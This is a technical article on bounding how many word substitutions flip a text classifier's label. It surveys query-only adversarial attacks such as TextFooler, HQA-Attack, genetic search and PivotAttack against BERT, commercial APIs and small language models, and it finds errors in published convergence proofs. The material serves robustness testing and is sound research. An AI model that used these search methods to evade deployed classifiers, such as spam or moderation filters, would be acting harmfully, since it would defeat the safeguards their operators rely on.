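# Certified robustness bounds for text classifiers from queries alone

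## What is being bounded, and what a query reveals

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative for movie reviews, or world, sports, business and science for news stories. Classifiers do well on ordinary text, but a change that a human reader would hardly notice can alter their answer. *TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023) gives several examples. In one, a classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, labels the review "An annoying orgy of excess and exploitation that has no point and goes nowhere" negative, but the label becomes positive when "unnerving" replaces "annoying". In another, the label of a review that finds a film "hugely entertaining" changes from positive to negative when "funnier" replaces "entertaining".

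The quantity being bounded is the smallest number of words that must be replaced to change a classifier's label. For some reviews it is one, and for other texts it may be higher. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a review in which "best" becomes "better", "made" becomes "delivered" and "films" becomes "movies". If a classifier changes its label on the altered review, three replacements are enough, but two of the three might have been enough, or a single replacement elsewhere in the review. Someone who can only send texts to the classifier and read its answers has to send more texts to find out.

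### The minimum flip count

A robustness guarantee must first specify which changes to a text are allowed. Without a limit, the question is trivial, because anyone can turn a bad review into a good one by replacing "bad" with "good". The words an attacker may replace are the text's editable positions, and q is the number of them. Each position has a list of permitted replacements, called its substitutes. For simplicity, suppose every list contains z words, not counting the original. The substitution set consists of all texts reachable through these replacements, in any combination. Every guarantee covers only the texts in this set, so its value depends on how the lists are compiled and whether the new texts keep the original's meaning.

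The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. Write f for the classifier, x for the original text, S(x) for its substitution set and H for the Hamming distance. The minimum flip count is then

d* = min { H(x, x′) : x′ in S(x) and f(x′) ≠ f(x) },

and it is infinite if no text in the set gets a different label. (Some authors compare with the correct label instead of the classifier's own answer to x. For a text that the classifier gets right, this makes no difference.)

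Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give an idea of typical values. They tried every permitted change of up to four words on 200 test texts from each of several datasets. With BERT classifying short movie reviews, one replacement was enough to flip 20 percent of the texts. Another 20 percent needed two, 16.5 percent needed three and 11 percent needed four. None of the changes flipped the remaining 32.5 percent, so their d* is at least 5.

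Often we can't find the exact value of d*, the smallest number of replacements an attack needs to succeed, and can show only that it is, say, at least 5. We then work with a lower bound L and an upper bound U, so that L ≤ d* ≤ U. An attacker with fewer than L replacements cannot succeed, while one with U or more can. For any number from L to U − 1, we don't yet know whether an attack can succeed. When L equals U, the bounds have converged and d* is known exactly. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses the same division for images with altered pixels.

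L starts at 1 because zero replacements leave the text unchanged. The flip in the "unnerving" example gives U = 1, which equals L, so the example needs no further work.

### Two numbers under one name

Suppose that three replacements can change a review's label but no fewer can. Then d* is 3, and the safe radius, the largest number of replacements that can never change the label, is 2. The safe radius is always d* minus 1, but the distinction matters because papers use "maximal safe radius" or "maximum safe radius" for both numbers.

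The phrase "maximal safe radius" is unambiguous when distance is continuous. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measures how far a text moves in the embedding space, where a network represents each word as a list of numbers. It defines the maximal safe radius both as the distance to the nearest point where the label changes and as the largest distance within which the label holds. These distances are equal because a text can move arbitrarily close to the boundary without its label changing. When distance is instead the number of replaced words, the two definitions differ by one.

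Both readings occur in Sun and Ruan. Their first definition takes the largest distance δ such that every text at distance δ or less keeps its label, which is 2 in the example. Their second takes the smallest distance to a text with another label, which is 3, and they treat this as the maximum safe radius once it is certified to be the minimum. The image paper by Ruan and colleagues has the same inconsistency. Its definition of a safe ball includes only points strictly nearer than d, so the largest safe d is 3. But its algorithm sets the maximum safe radius to t minus 1 when it finds the first flip among changes of t pixels, which gives 2. Yang and colleagues keep to the safe radius.

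A reported lower bound may be a safe radius rather than a flip count. If no change of up to p words flips the label, then d* is at least p + 1, so L = p + 1, but Sun and Ruan record p at that point. In their worked example, a Yelp review, they give a lower bound of 1 and an upper bound of 9 after trying all single-word changes, and report that the bounds meet at 3 after trying three-word changes. The 3 is a flip count but the 1 is a safe radius, so the first lower bound on d* should be 2.

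The slip can also create unnecessary work. Suppose no one-word or two-word change flips the label, and a three-word change that does has already been found. Then d* is 3. A tester who has recorded the bounds as 2 and 3 still sees a gap, and may try every three-word change to close it. Ruan and colleagues avoid this on one photograph given to the image classifier AlexNet. They run only the single-pixel stage and report convergence at 2.

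### How fast the levels grow

Level p is the set of all texts in the substitution set that differ from the original in exactly p words. To make one, choose p of the q editable positions, then choose one of z substitutes for each. The number of texts at level p is therefore

C(q, p) × z^p,

where C(q, p) is the number of ways to pick p things out of q.

A review with q = 10 editable words and z = 5 substitutes for each has 50 texts at level 1, 1,125 at level 2, 15,000 at level 3 and 131,250 at level 4. These numbers grow because there are more ways to choose the positions and each further position multiplies the choices by z. Going from level p to level p + 1 multiplies the size by z(q − p)/(p + 1), which is 22.5 from level 1 to level 2 and 8.75 from level 3 to level 4. The levels keep growing until nearly all the editable words have changed. All the levels and the original text add up to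 (1 + z)^q texts, about 60 million in this small example. For the longer reviews in the IMDB collection, Jia and colleagues put the median number of possible texts at 10^31 and the largest at 10^271.

For a fixed p, the size of level p is at most (qz)^p / p!, so it grows only as the pth power of the text's length. Yang and colleagues build on this to prove that one can check any fixed number of replacements in polynomial time, though a polynomial of degree 6 or 7 still means a very large number of queries in practice.

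Some published counts differ from the formula. Sun and Ruan give q!/(q − p)! × z^p, which counts the same positions again for each order and so overstates the number of distinct texts by a factor of p!, or six at level 3. Yang and colleagues use C(q, r) × v^r, where v includes the original word as an option. Their expression therefore covers all levels up to r, but counts some texts more than once. In the example above, it gives 25,920 for r = 3, while the true total is 16,176, including the original text.

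### What comes back from a query

With label access, a query returns only the predicted class. With score access, it also returns the classifier's confidence in each class, so a tester can see confidence in "negative" drop from 95 to 60 percent even if the label stays the same. With access to the weights, a tester can also compute which words the output is most sensitive to, and can track a whole set of inputs through the network's layers without submitting any individual text.

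Scores help greatly in the search for a flip. At each step, Yang and colleagues' search algorithm keeps and extends only a limited number of texts, those with the lowest confidence in the correct label. Sun and Ruan rank replacements by how much they shift the confidence. But for their lower bound, they compare the original label with the labels of all the texts at a given level, and label access would be enough for that step.

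A high confidence score on one text can replace queries on neighbouring texts only if one knows a limit on how much the confidence can change from one text to the next. Without that limit, a classifier that is 99 percent confident on one text could still flip on a neighbouring one, so each answer is evidence about one text only. Ruan and colleagues assume such a limit for images because a pixel can take a continuum of values, and they need the limit to cover the values between those they sample. A list of substitutes is finite, so a tester can try every entry without this assumption.

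### One text against all the others

One text is enough to prove an upper bound, however it was found. If replacing three words in a review changes the label, then U is 3, and anyone can check this by sending the edited review to the classifier again.

A lower bound is a claim about every text at the smaller distances. To show that d* is at least 3 for the review with 10 editable words, one must know that all 1,175 texts at levels 1 and 2 keep the label. If a tester has tried 1,174 of them and seen no flip, the results fit both a classifier that keeps the label on the last text, for which d* is at least 3, and one that changes it, for which d* is at most 2. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) state in *SAFER* that, without further information about the structure of the classifier, one has to examine every candidate. With queries alone, a search that skips any of these texts therefore cannot prove the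 bound, even if it finds no flip.

Yang and colleagues explain the difference using complexity theory. Finding a flip is in NP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. Here the proof is the flipped text. Certifying that no flip exists is in coNP, where a "no" answer has the short proof. They also worry that when a program reports finding no flip, an outsider can hardly tell whether there was none or the program had a bug. They therefore treat the full list of tested texts as the proof, since someone else can run through it again.

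The difference in their timings is largest on IMDB reviews. With BERT and up to three replacements, it took on average 8 seconds to find a flip where there was one and an hour and three quarters to establish that there was none. The short movie reviews show no such gap, and at four replacements finding a flip took longer than ruling one out. Perhaps the short reviews with no flip are mostly those with few editable words, which leave little to check.

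Researchers have dealt with the asymmetry in four ways. Some only search for a flip, using any heuristic that works, which guarantees only an upper bound on d*. Others, including Yang's and Sun's groups, check every text at level 1, then at level 2, and so on. This guarantees true bounds on d* for the deployed classifier for as long as the query budget of N texts lasts.

Ye and colleagues turn the original classifier into a smoothed one, which returns the most frequent answer over many random alterations of the input. Its answers are stable enough that label queries on randomly altered texts can yield a certificate. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change of a given size flips the label, or a statement to that effect with a stated probability of error, which Ye and colleagues set at, for example, 1 percent. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the original.

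Jia and colleagues use the network's weights, as do Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. For each layer, they compute a range that contains every value any permitted change could produce. If the ranges at the output rule out every other label, they have a certificate that covers all the permitted changes. Huang and colleagues give the example of a seven-word sentence that has 2,951 variants with up to three typing errors. Their method needs only two passes through the network instead of a check of each variant. But the ranges can be too wide, and then the method fails to certify a text whose label no permitted change would alter.

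## Searching for a small change that flips the label

Searching for a flip requires the least of the four approaches because a tester only has to send altered texts and read the answers. The search therefore works on any classifier, including one on a company's servers. In *HQA-Attack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran their search against Google's and Alibaba's online text classifiers. With at most 350 queries per movie review, they changed on average about 7 percent of the words to flip the label from Google's classifier and about 6 percent to flip the label from Alibaba's.

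Any text in the substitution set that flips the label proves an upper bound, so a search method can rely on guesswork. A poor search wastes queries but cannot produce a false bound. A tester can also run several methods on the same text and take the smallest number of changed words as U. Sun and Ruan's TextVerifier gets its upper bounds from a search of this kind, and La Malfa and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search to bound a distance in embedding space.

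### Greedy search with scores

Among score-based searches, TextFooler (Jin et al., 2020) is the most common baseline in later papers. It first deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much each deletion lowers the confidence in the original label. Starting with the top-ranked word, it tries synonyms and keeps the one that lowers the confidence most. If the label hasn't changed, it moves to the next word. It stops when the label flips, and U is the number of words replaced.

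For a review with 10 editable words and 5 substitutes for each, this takes at most 60 queries, 10 for the ranking and 50 for the replacements. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (Li and Yang, 2022) reports query counts for longer texts, using BERT as the classifier and 1,000 texts from each of three collections. The IMDB reviews average 215 words, so the ranking alone takes about 215 queries, and the whole search took an average of 1,134. The table gives the average number of queries per text and the average share of words changed.

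| Search | IMDB (215 words) | Yelp (152 words) | AG News (43 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (TextFooler) | 1,134 queries, 6.1% | 827 queries, 13.9% | 357 queries, 22.0% |
| Greedy, modified by Li and Yang | 404 queries, 6.1% | 471 queries, 13.7% | 188 queries, 26.6% |
| Genetic | 6,493 queries, 4.9% | 6,137 queries, 10.1% | 3,495 queries, 16.9% |
| Genetic, modified by Li and Yang | 212 queries, 7.6% | 187 queries, 12.1% | 177 queries, 20.1% |

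For an IMDB review of average length, 6.1 percent is about 13 words. That leaves a wide gap above L = 1, and part of it may come from the method. Greedy search never undoes a replacement, even if later ones have made it unnecessary. The ranking can also be misleading. If deleting a word hardly affects the confidence, TextFooler ranks it low and may change a dozen other words before trying it, even when one of its synonyms would flip the label by itself.

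Li and Yang save queries by learning from earlier ones. Instead of ranking words by deletion, they fit a logistic regression to all the texts they have sent so far and use it to estimate which words tend to be involved in flips. They also record the direction in embedding space of the replacement that lowered the confidence most, and for the next word they try only synonyms that lie in a similar direction.

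They report a reduction by a factor of 3 to 30. Their results show a factor of 20 to 33 for genetic search, but for greedy search it is only 2.8 on IMDB and below 2 on the other two collections. For genetic search, they took the original figures from another paper and ran their own variant of the algorithm with only about five texts at a time, so the smaller number of texts may account for some of the reduction.

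The number of changed words matters more than the number of queries for bounding d*. When Li and Yang added only their rule for choosing synonyms to the greedy search, the search took 829 queries on IMDB but changed just 4.2 percent of the words, about 9 instead of 13. With only the new ranking, it took 430 queries and changed 8.7 percent. A tester who can make the extra 400 queries gets a much lower U by using the synonym rule.

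*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) tries to match the effectiveness of ranking every word while using fewer queries, by combining that approach with a selection method called BinarySelect.

### Population search and Bayesian optimization

A genetic search works on a population of altered texts instead of one. In each round it sends them to the classifier and picks as parents those that receive the lowest confidence scores for the original label. It combines pairs of parents by taking each word from one or the other, makes a few random replacements in the offspring, and starts the next round with these offspring. This can bring together replacements that have little effect separately, which a greedy search may pass over. However, the search in the table used 6,493 queries per IMDB review.

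In the table, genetic search changed fewer words on average than greedy search (4.9 percent against 6.1), but it also flipped far fewer texts. BERT's accuracy on these reviews fell from 87.8 percent to 45.7 percent after the genetic search and to 13.6 percent after the greedy one. If the genetic search succeeded mainly on texts that need few changes, its average would be low for that reason alone. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, saw this in their tests, where weaker versions of their method changed fewer words because they flipped mostly the easy texts. To compare the searches' upper bounds fairly, the averages would have to cover the same texts.

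Bayesian optimization uses each answer to choose the next query. *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (Suya, Tian and colleagues, 2017) applies it to spam filters. A statistical model predicts the filter's confidence in the original label for every possible input and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The attack then queries an input, within the allowed amount of change, where the predicted confidence is low or the uncertainty is high. It updates the model with the answer and repeats until the label flips. Against a neural network, with only a small change allowed, this took 16 queries on average, while random search took more than 400.

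These emails were lists of 55 numbers, and the tests changed those numbers rather than words. A small change to a number usually has a small effect, so one answer helps the model predict the answers for all nearby inputs. Word substitutions have no built-in measure of distance, so whoever applies the method to text must first decide which texts count as similar. Lee and colleagues published a version for text and other sequences in 2022.

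### Restoring words in a text that has already flipped

With label access, greedy search cannot tell useful replacements from useless ones, because every query returns the same label until one flips it. Many label-access methods therefore start from a text whose label has already flipped. Liu and colleagues find one by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs throughout the text with random synonyms, drawn from lists of 50, and repeating this until the label changes. On IMDB reviews, this left BERT correct on only 0.1 percent of the texts. Nearly every review therefore has a finite d* for these lists, but the first U is very high.

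The search then restores original words one at a time. For each changed word, a separate model estimates how close in meaning the text would be to the original if that word were restored, without querying the classifier. The search tries the restorations in order of this estimate and keeps the first one that leaves the label flipped. It then starts a new round with the remaining changed words, and stops when restoring any one of them would undo the flip. Each restored word lowers U by one, because the label is still flipped with one fewer change.

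With a convolutional network classifying IMDB reviews, the random start changed 31 percent of the words, or about 67 in a review of 215. Restoring original words, without a guided choice of synonyms, cut the share of changed words to 3.9 percent, about 8 words. The full method also swaps the remaining synonyms for ones closer in meaning, which cut the share to 3.3 percent, about 7 words. A swap does not itself reduce the number of changed words, but it may allow another word to be restored.

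Liu and colleagues also work out how many queries restoring takes. Let n be the number of changed words at the start. If the first attempt in every round succeeds, the total is about n. If only the last one does, it is n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2, which grows with the square of n. For the review that goes from 67 changed words to 8, the total is between 67 and 2,250 queries, and the upper figure is more than twice the 1,000 they allowed per text. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also starts from a heavily changed text, where labels become informative because some substitutions bring the old label back and others do not. It uses this history to estimate which words matter, and so which changes to undo.

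Against BERT, with 1,000 queries per text, HQA-Attack changed 3.6 percent of the words in IMDB reviews, or about 8 words. TextFooler changed about 13, even though it used scores and slightly more queries. The two methods have different rules for permitted synonyms, so restoring original words may not explain the whole difference. A tester with score access could still restore words after a greedy search, and each successful restoration would lower U.

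Even when no single word can be restored without undoing the flip, a smaller set of changes may exist. Suppose the random start has changed five words, and the label flips whenever the first three are all changed or the last two are both changed. If the search restores the fourth word first, the first three changes still flip the label, so it can restore the fifth as well. It then stops because restoring any of the first three would bring the old label back. It reports U = 3, although changing only the last two words would have been enough.

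The search can also get stuck because of the synonyms it drew. A different synonym for one of the remaining words might flip the label on its own. Two words may also interact so that restoring either one undoes the flip but restoring both does not. For a text with 8 changed words, a tester could check for such interactions by trying all 254 texts that restore some but not all of the words. This would find the smallest flip possible with these 8 replacements, but other synonyms or positions might flip the label with fewer changes.

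*TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) also uses only labels, but starts from the original text and adds changes. In place of scores, it queries the classifier with single sentences and groups of sentences, and prefers a synonym that flips the label of one of these parts even if the full text keeps its label. Once the full text flips, it restores each original word that can be put back without undoing the flip. On IMDB reviews, fewer than seven changed words remained on average. Saxena says that the heuristics do not guarantee the shortest route to a flip and that the search space is exponential.

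One remedy is to restore a word and then run a new genetic search for a flip from scratch, as TAMPERS does in *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (2022). This can find synonyms that the first search missed, but repeating the search requires many queries, the main limitation given in the paper. Despite the title, the method lowers U without proving that it has reached the minimum.

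### Recent methods, and language models as classifiers

According to *LimeAttack* (2023), methods that start from a heavily changed text spend many queries on reducing the changes and depend on where they start. *LimeAttack* searches from the original text instead. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the original text, with a limit of only 100 queries per text. It looks for a small set of words such that, if they are kept, masking the other words at random rarely changes the label. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", that set is "great" and "character".

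To find such a set, Liang and colleagues treat each candidate as a slot machine with an unknown payout, where one pull is a query with some of the other words masked. A standard algorithm decides which candidates need more pulls to tell them apart. The search then replaces the words in the chosen set with synonyms. With BERT, it flipped the label on 47.5 percent of short movie reviews, against 41.3 percent for the best of seven other methods. On Yelp reviews it flipped 9.7 percent, the same as the best of the other methods, but changed only 1 percent of the words. That is one or two words in a review of average length, so for many of these texts U must already equal L.

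Some recent tests use language models as classifiers. Liang and colleagues tried Google's Gemma 3 and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. When Qwen2.5 had only an instruction, their search flipped its labels on 93.5 percent of texts from a ten-topic Yahoo collection. After Qwen2.5 was trained on the task, the search flipped 46.2 percent of the Yahoo labels and 3.9 percent of the labels on Yelp reviews. This model is much smaller than current frontier models, so these rates may not hold for larger ones, but the procedure would be the same.

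A tester can also prompt a language model for its confidence in an answer, which gives a rough score even when the service returns only a label. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) uses this score to guide word substitutions. It compares the results with two methods that start from a heavily changed text, and with one that has the model rewrite the text with synonyms, up to twenty times, until the model's answer changes. *LBA* (2026) uses only labels and a low query limit, and draws its samples using prior knowledge and the answers to earlier queries.

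The method that finds the most flips depends on the classifier, so a tester who doesn't know the classifier can hardly choose the best one in advance. Chen and colleagues gave each method 1,000 queries per text and counted a flip only if it changed at most 10 percent of the words and kept the text very similar to the original. On single sentences from movie reviews, LimeAttack flipped 47.2 percent of labels and HQA-Attack 18.5 percent when Qwen2.5 was prompted with an instruction. When Qwen2.5 was trained for the task, LimeAttack flipped 22.9 percent and HQA-Attack 37.5 percent.

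### When the search finds nothing

If a search uses up its N queries without a flip, L does not change. In a failed greedy run on the review with 10 editable words, for example, ten of the 60 queries delete a word and so fall outside the substitution set. The other 50 are spread over ten levels, five at each, because the search keeps one replacement before it tries the next word. The run tested only five of the 50 texts at level 1 and five of the 1,125 at level 2, so it does not show that d* is at least 2.

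Chen and colleagues provide direct evidence that failed searches miss flips. They run three methods in a fixed order, HQA-Attack, then one called VIWHard, then TextHacker. Each starts afresh from the original text, and all three share the 1,000 queries. On movie-review sentences with the trained Qwen2.5, this chain flipped 42.0 percent, against 37.5 percent for the best of the seven single methods. (Chaining does not help automatically. The three methods that were strongest in preliminary tests, run in sequence, flipped 49.5 percent of the Yahoo texts, fewer than the 55.8 percent that HQA-Attack flipped alone.)

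One example is a 13-word sentence about a film's "ability to spoof both black and white stereotypes equally". The search methods HQA-Attack and VIWHard put "smoothly" and "gently", respectively, in the first position, but neither word changed the label given by the classifier, a smaller version of BERT. The chain then found that "warmly" in the same position flips the label. The 10 percent limit permits only one change in 13 words, so d* is 1.

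Some authors nevertheless treat a failed search as a sign of robustness. Suya and colleagues limit their own method to 50 queries and random search to 500, and take exceeding the limit as an indication that no flip exists. Liang and colleagues give up on some texts before searching. They send copies with randomly masked words, and if nearly all of them keep the label, they drop the text as unlikely to flip. This is a sensible way to save queries, and on Yelp, with 300 queries per text, it raised the share of flipped texts from 13.8 to 15.2 percent. But a dropped text has no lower bound above 1, because the masks are not permitted substitutes and even a sample of permitted texts can miss a rare flip. If exactly one of the 1,175 texts at levels 1 and 2 of the 10-word review flips the label, 100 different texts drawn at random miss it 91 percent of the time.

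Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) use a stopping rule in *Single Word Change is All You Need* and are careful about what they claim it proves. They found that many published attacks succeed by changing a single word, including 49 percent of TextFooler's successful attacks on movie reviews. So they measure how often one word is enough, allowing any word in the classifier's vocabulary as a replacement, even if it changes the sentence's meaning. To score robustness, they pair sentences with vocabulary words and calculate the share of pairs in which the label stays the same no matter which single word of the sentence is replaced by the vocabulary word.

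With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a news text of 43 words has about 1.3 million single-word changes. Xu and colleagues rank these by how likely they are to flip the label, try them in order and stop after m failures in a row. They count the untried changes as not flipping the label. Any flip they miss makes the classifier look more robust than it is, so their score is an upper bound on the true robustness. In general, the bound becomes exact only as m goes to infinity, when the search tries every change.

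Someone with queries alone also cannot compute the ranking because, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, it requires the classifier's weights. For each position, they mask the word and compute the gradient of the classifier's confidence, which is the rate at which the confidence changes as the numbers representing the masked word change. They use this gradient to estimate the effects of all 30,000 words at once. The attacker they have in mind is an insider who leaks the most effective words. A tester without the weights would have to rank the changes another way, but the stopping rule would still give a bound on the same side.

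For an individual text, L stays at 1 after m failed attempts in a row, however good the ranking was. To check their estimates, Xu and colleagues also tried every possible one-word change, which took 720 seconds per text on the news collection.

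## Checking every small change until the bounds meet

If a tester sends the classifier every text at level 1 and the label never changes, no single replacement can flip it, and L rises from 1 to 2. If no text at level 2 changes the label either, L rises to 3. This method needs only labels, so it works on the deployed classifier whatever its internal design. Its lower bounds are certain, not just probable, as long as the classifier always gives the same answer to the same text. A separate search for texts that flip the label gives the upper bound U, so the two methods together bound d* from both sides.

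The search is an anytime algorithm, meaning that it gives valid bounds whenever the tester stops it. Suppose the budget runs out halfway through level 3, and the smallest flip found so far changes six words. Levels 1 and 2 are clear, so d* is at least 3 and at most 6. The tested half of level 3 doesn't raise L, but the tester can resume from there later.

The drawback is the number of texts, which grows so quickly that testers rarely get past the first three or four levels.

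### The method for images

Ruan and colleagues developed this approach for image classifiers in a tool called L0-TRE, where a change means giving a pixel a new value. (L0 is a common name for the Hamming distance.) The tool tries changes to one pixel, then to two, and so on. At stage t, it tries a grid of values for every set of t pixels. In the tests on handwritten digits, the grid had four values per pixel. For each set, the tool records the largest drop in confidence in the original label, then sorts the sets by this drop.

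The lower bound comes from the change at the top of the list. If that change doesn't flip the label, the tool counts all changes of t pixels as safe. For the upper bound, the tool applies the changes on the list cumulatively until the label flips, then tries to undo any that weren't needed.

Checking only the top change can miss a label flip when there are more than two classes. Suppose changing one pixel lowers the confidence in "7" to 40 percent, with the rest split evenly between "1" and "9", so the label is still "7". Changing a different pixel lowers the confidence only to 45 percent, but the other 55 percent all goes to "1", so the label flips. L0-TRE would check the first change and miss the second, even though it has already queried both. Comparing all the labels would fix this without more queries.

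In the main test of convergence, Ruan and colleagues ran the tool on 5,300 images of digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, for up to three stages. The tool's estimate for each image is the midpoint between the two bounds. After the first stage, which took less than a tenth of a second per image, the average estimate was 1.97 pixels, within 7 percent of the final average of 2.1. However, the tool should be fast on a classifier that flips after about two pixel changes. In the 2019 version of the paper, Ruan and colleagues say that they used this network to discuss convergence and that it is the less robust of their two networks.

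They also picked out one of the worst cases, an image with a lower bound of 1 and an upper bound of 27 after the first stage. The second stage reduced the gap from 26 to 1. The recorded lower bound of 2 is a safe radius, so a gap of 1 means the bounds had met, with d* equal to 3.

The upper bound probably fell from 27 to 3 because some pixels matter much more together than separately. The first stage ranks pixels by each one's effect alone, so it can rank these pixels low. The same can happen with words.

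### TextVerifier, stage by stage

Sun and Ruan adapted the method to text in TextVerifier. For each level p, starting with p = 1, their tool goes through five stages:

1. It filters out words that carry little meaning. The remaining words are the q editable positions.
2. It lists every set of p editable positions.
3. It gives each position its list of z synonyms, chosen by comparing word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to reflect similarity in meaning.
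4. It scores every text at level p by how much the confidence in the original label drops. If the label has changed, it adds the rise in confidence in the new label.
5. For each set of positions, it keeps the highest score over all choices of synonyms, and sorts the sets by this score.

By the end of stage 4, the classifier has answered for every text at level p, so the lower-bound test needs no further queries. The tool compares all the labels with the original one, which avoids the problem with L0-TRE's test. If any label differs, the tool has found a flip with p words, and since all the earlier levels are clear, d* = p and the work is done. If none differs, L is p + 1. (Sun and Ruan record p, the safe radius.)

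When level p is clear, the tool looks for an upper bound by changing more words. Starting from the original text, it makes the replacements for the top set of positions, then adds those for the second set, and so on down the list. It sends all these cumulative texts to the classifier together and takes the first one with a different label. If that text combines i sets, Sun and Ruan put the upper bound at i × p words. This word count is exact for p = 1, but pairs can overlap. For example, replacing A and B and then A and C changes three words, while i × p is four. The product is still a valid upper bound, but counting the words that differ can give a lower one.

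The tool then removes redundant changes. It restores each changed word on its own and ranks the words by how little restoring them matters. It then restores them cumulatively in that order. Among the resulting texts whose label is still flipped, it keeps the one with the most original words. For m changed words, this takes about 2m queries, while restoring words in rounds, as HQA-Attack does, can take m(m + 1)/2. But the tool fixes the order at the start, so it can miss a restoration that would become possible after others.

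### Four words, worked through

In this example, a classifier gives a text a score of 5 and changes the label if the score falls to 0 or below. Four words, A, B, C and D, each have one substitute. Replacing A or B lowers the score by 2. Replacing C or D alone lowers it by 1, but replacing both lowers it by 5. Otherwise, the effects add up. The table gives the score of every text in the substitution set except the original.

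| Level | Words replaced and resulting score |
|---|---|
| 1 | A: 3, B: 3, C: 4, D: 4 |
| 2 | AB: 1, AC: 2, AD: 2, BC: 2, BD: 2, CD: 0 |
| 3 | ABC: 0, ABD: 0, ACD: −2, BCD: −2 |
| 4 | ABCD: −4 |

The tool begins with the four texts at level 1. All their scores are positive, so L = 2. The ranking is A, B, C, D, with ties broken alphabetically. Replacing A brings the score to 3. Replacing B as well brings it to 1, and then replacing C brings it to 0, which flips the label, so U = 3.

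The tool now tries restoring the changed words one at a time. The score goes back to 2 without A, 2 without B, and 1 without C, so each restoration undoes the flip. A search that stopped here would report three changed words, none of them redundant.

At level 2, the tool tests all six pairs, and replacing C and D flips the label. No single replacement flips it, so d* = 2.

The greedy search missed this pair because C and D seem to be the least useful words when tested alone. A tester who worked through level 2 in order of the level-1 scores would try C with D last. The order affects how soon the tester finds the flip but not the result. Yang and colleagues suggest testing the most sensitive positions first, using the gradient if the weights are available. That can save time when there is a flip, but when there is none, the tester has to go through the whole level.

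The example takes 11 queries after the original text: ten for levels 1 and 2, and one for the text with A, B and C replaced. The ten already include the restored texts, so a tester who records the answers doesn't need to send those texts again.

### Why the bounds must meet

Every text in the substitution set except the original belongs to exactly one level, because it differs from the original in a specific number of words.

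If levels 1 to k − 1 are clear, any text that flips the label must be at level k or higher, so d* ≥ k. If the tester also knows one flip at level k, then k replacements are enough, so d* ≤ k and therefore d* = k.

The procedure must also end, because there are only q levels and each contains a finite number of texts. The tester works up from the lowest level. If the tester finds a flip, the levels below are already clear, so d* is known. If all q levels are clear, no permitted combination changes the label, and d* is infinite.

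The proof does not depend on how the tester found the flip at level k. If a search has already found a three-word flip, the tester only has to clear levels 1 and 2. A good upper bound is useful in practice mainly because it lets the tester skip the last level, which is usually much larger than all the earlier ones together. In the four-word example, a search that tried C with D would have given U = 2, and checking the four texts at level 1 would then have completed the proof.

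The proof requires a fixed list of substitutes, a classifier whose answers don't change during the test, and a query for every text in the levels that the tester counts as clear. It doesn't require scores or any assumption that similar texts get similar answers.

### Where the published proofs go wrong

Sun and Ruan state four results to support their guarantees. Their argument for the lower bound is essentially the first half of the proof above. If a smaller flip existed, the tool would have found it at an earlier level. The other three results have problems, although the conclusion that the bounds eventually meet is correct.

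By the theorem, the upper bound never rises from one level to the next, but with a greedy search it may. A new example has five words, A to E, and a score of 9. Replacing any one of A, B and C lowers the score by 2, replacing any two lowers it by 4, and replacing all three lowers it by 9. Replacing D or E alone lowers it by 1, and replacing both lowers it by 5.

At level 1 the tool ranks A, B and C first. Replacing them in turn brings the score to 7, 5 and then 0, which flips the label. Restoring any one of them would undo the flip, so U = 3. At level 2 no pair flips the label. The pair with the largest effect is D with E, which leaves a score of 4, followed by A with B. Replacing all four words brings the score to 0, and restoring any one of them would again undo the flip, so the upper bound at level 2 is 4, one more than at level 1.

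The published proof assumes that a larger drop in confidence means fewer changed words. In the example, changing the best pair of words lowers the score by 5 and changing the best single word lowers it by 2, yet the search that starts from the pair has to change more words to flip the label. Ruan and colleagues make the same assumption in their proof for images.

A tester can fix this by keeping the smallest upper bound found so far, which can never rise. Sun and Ruan don't describe this step. In the five-word example, a tester who keeps the 3 can stop after level 2, because L is then also 3, while one who replaces it with 4 still has a gap and goes on to level 3. The bounds converge to the same answer either way, but the extra level may take more queries than all the previous levels combined.

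The proof of convergence itself contains a plainer mistake, the claim that both bounds approach q as p does, so the difference between them disappears. If that were right, the smallest flip would always involve replacing every editable word, but in the four-word example q is 4 and the bounds meet at 2. The claim also contradicts the previous theorem, since an upper bound that starts at 3 and never rises can't approach 4. The proof for images has the same step, with the number of pixels in place of q. The gap closes when the rising lower bound reaches a flip, or when a search finds a flip at the level just above the cleared ones.

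The remaining theorem, from the image method, limits the error from testing only pixel values on a grid. It assumes that the classifier is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its confidence on two inputs differs by at most a constant K times the distance between them. The lowest confidence found on the grid then exceeds the true minimum by at most an amount proportional to K times the grid spacing.

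A finite list of synonyms has no values between its entries, so the theorem adds nothing for text. La Malfa and colleagues work in embedding space, which is continuous, and their bounds can leave a substitution undecided. The bounds show that replacing "strange" with "odd" is safe, but "timeless" lies between the lower and upper bounds, so their method cannot guarantee that it keeps the label. With a word list, a single query shows whether "timeless" keeps the label.

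Even for images, the theorem rules out a label flip between grid points only if the original label's lead at every grid point is larger than the possible error. L0-TRE compares labels without checking this lead, so its test can establish safety only for the four values it tries per pixel.

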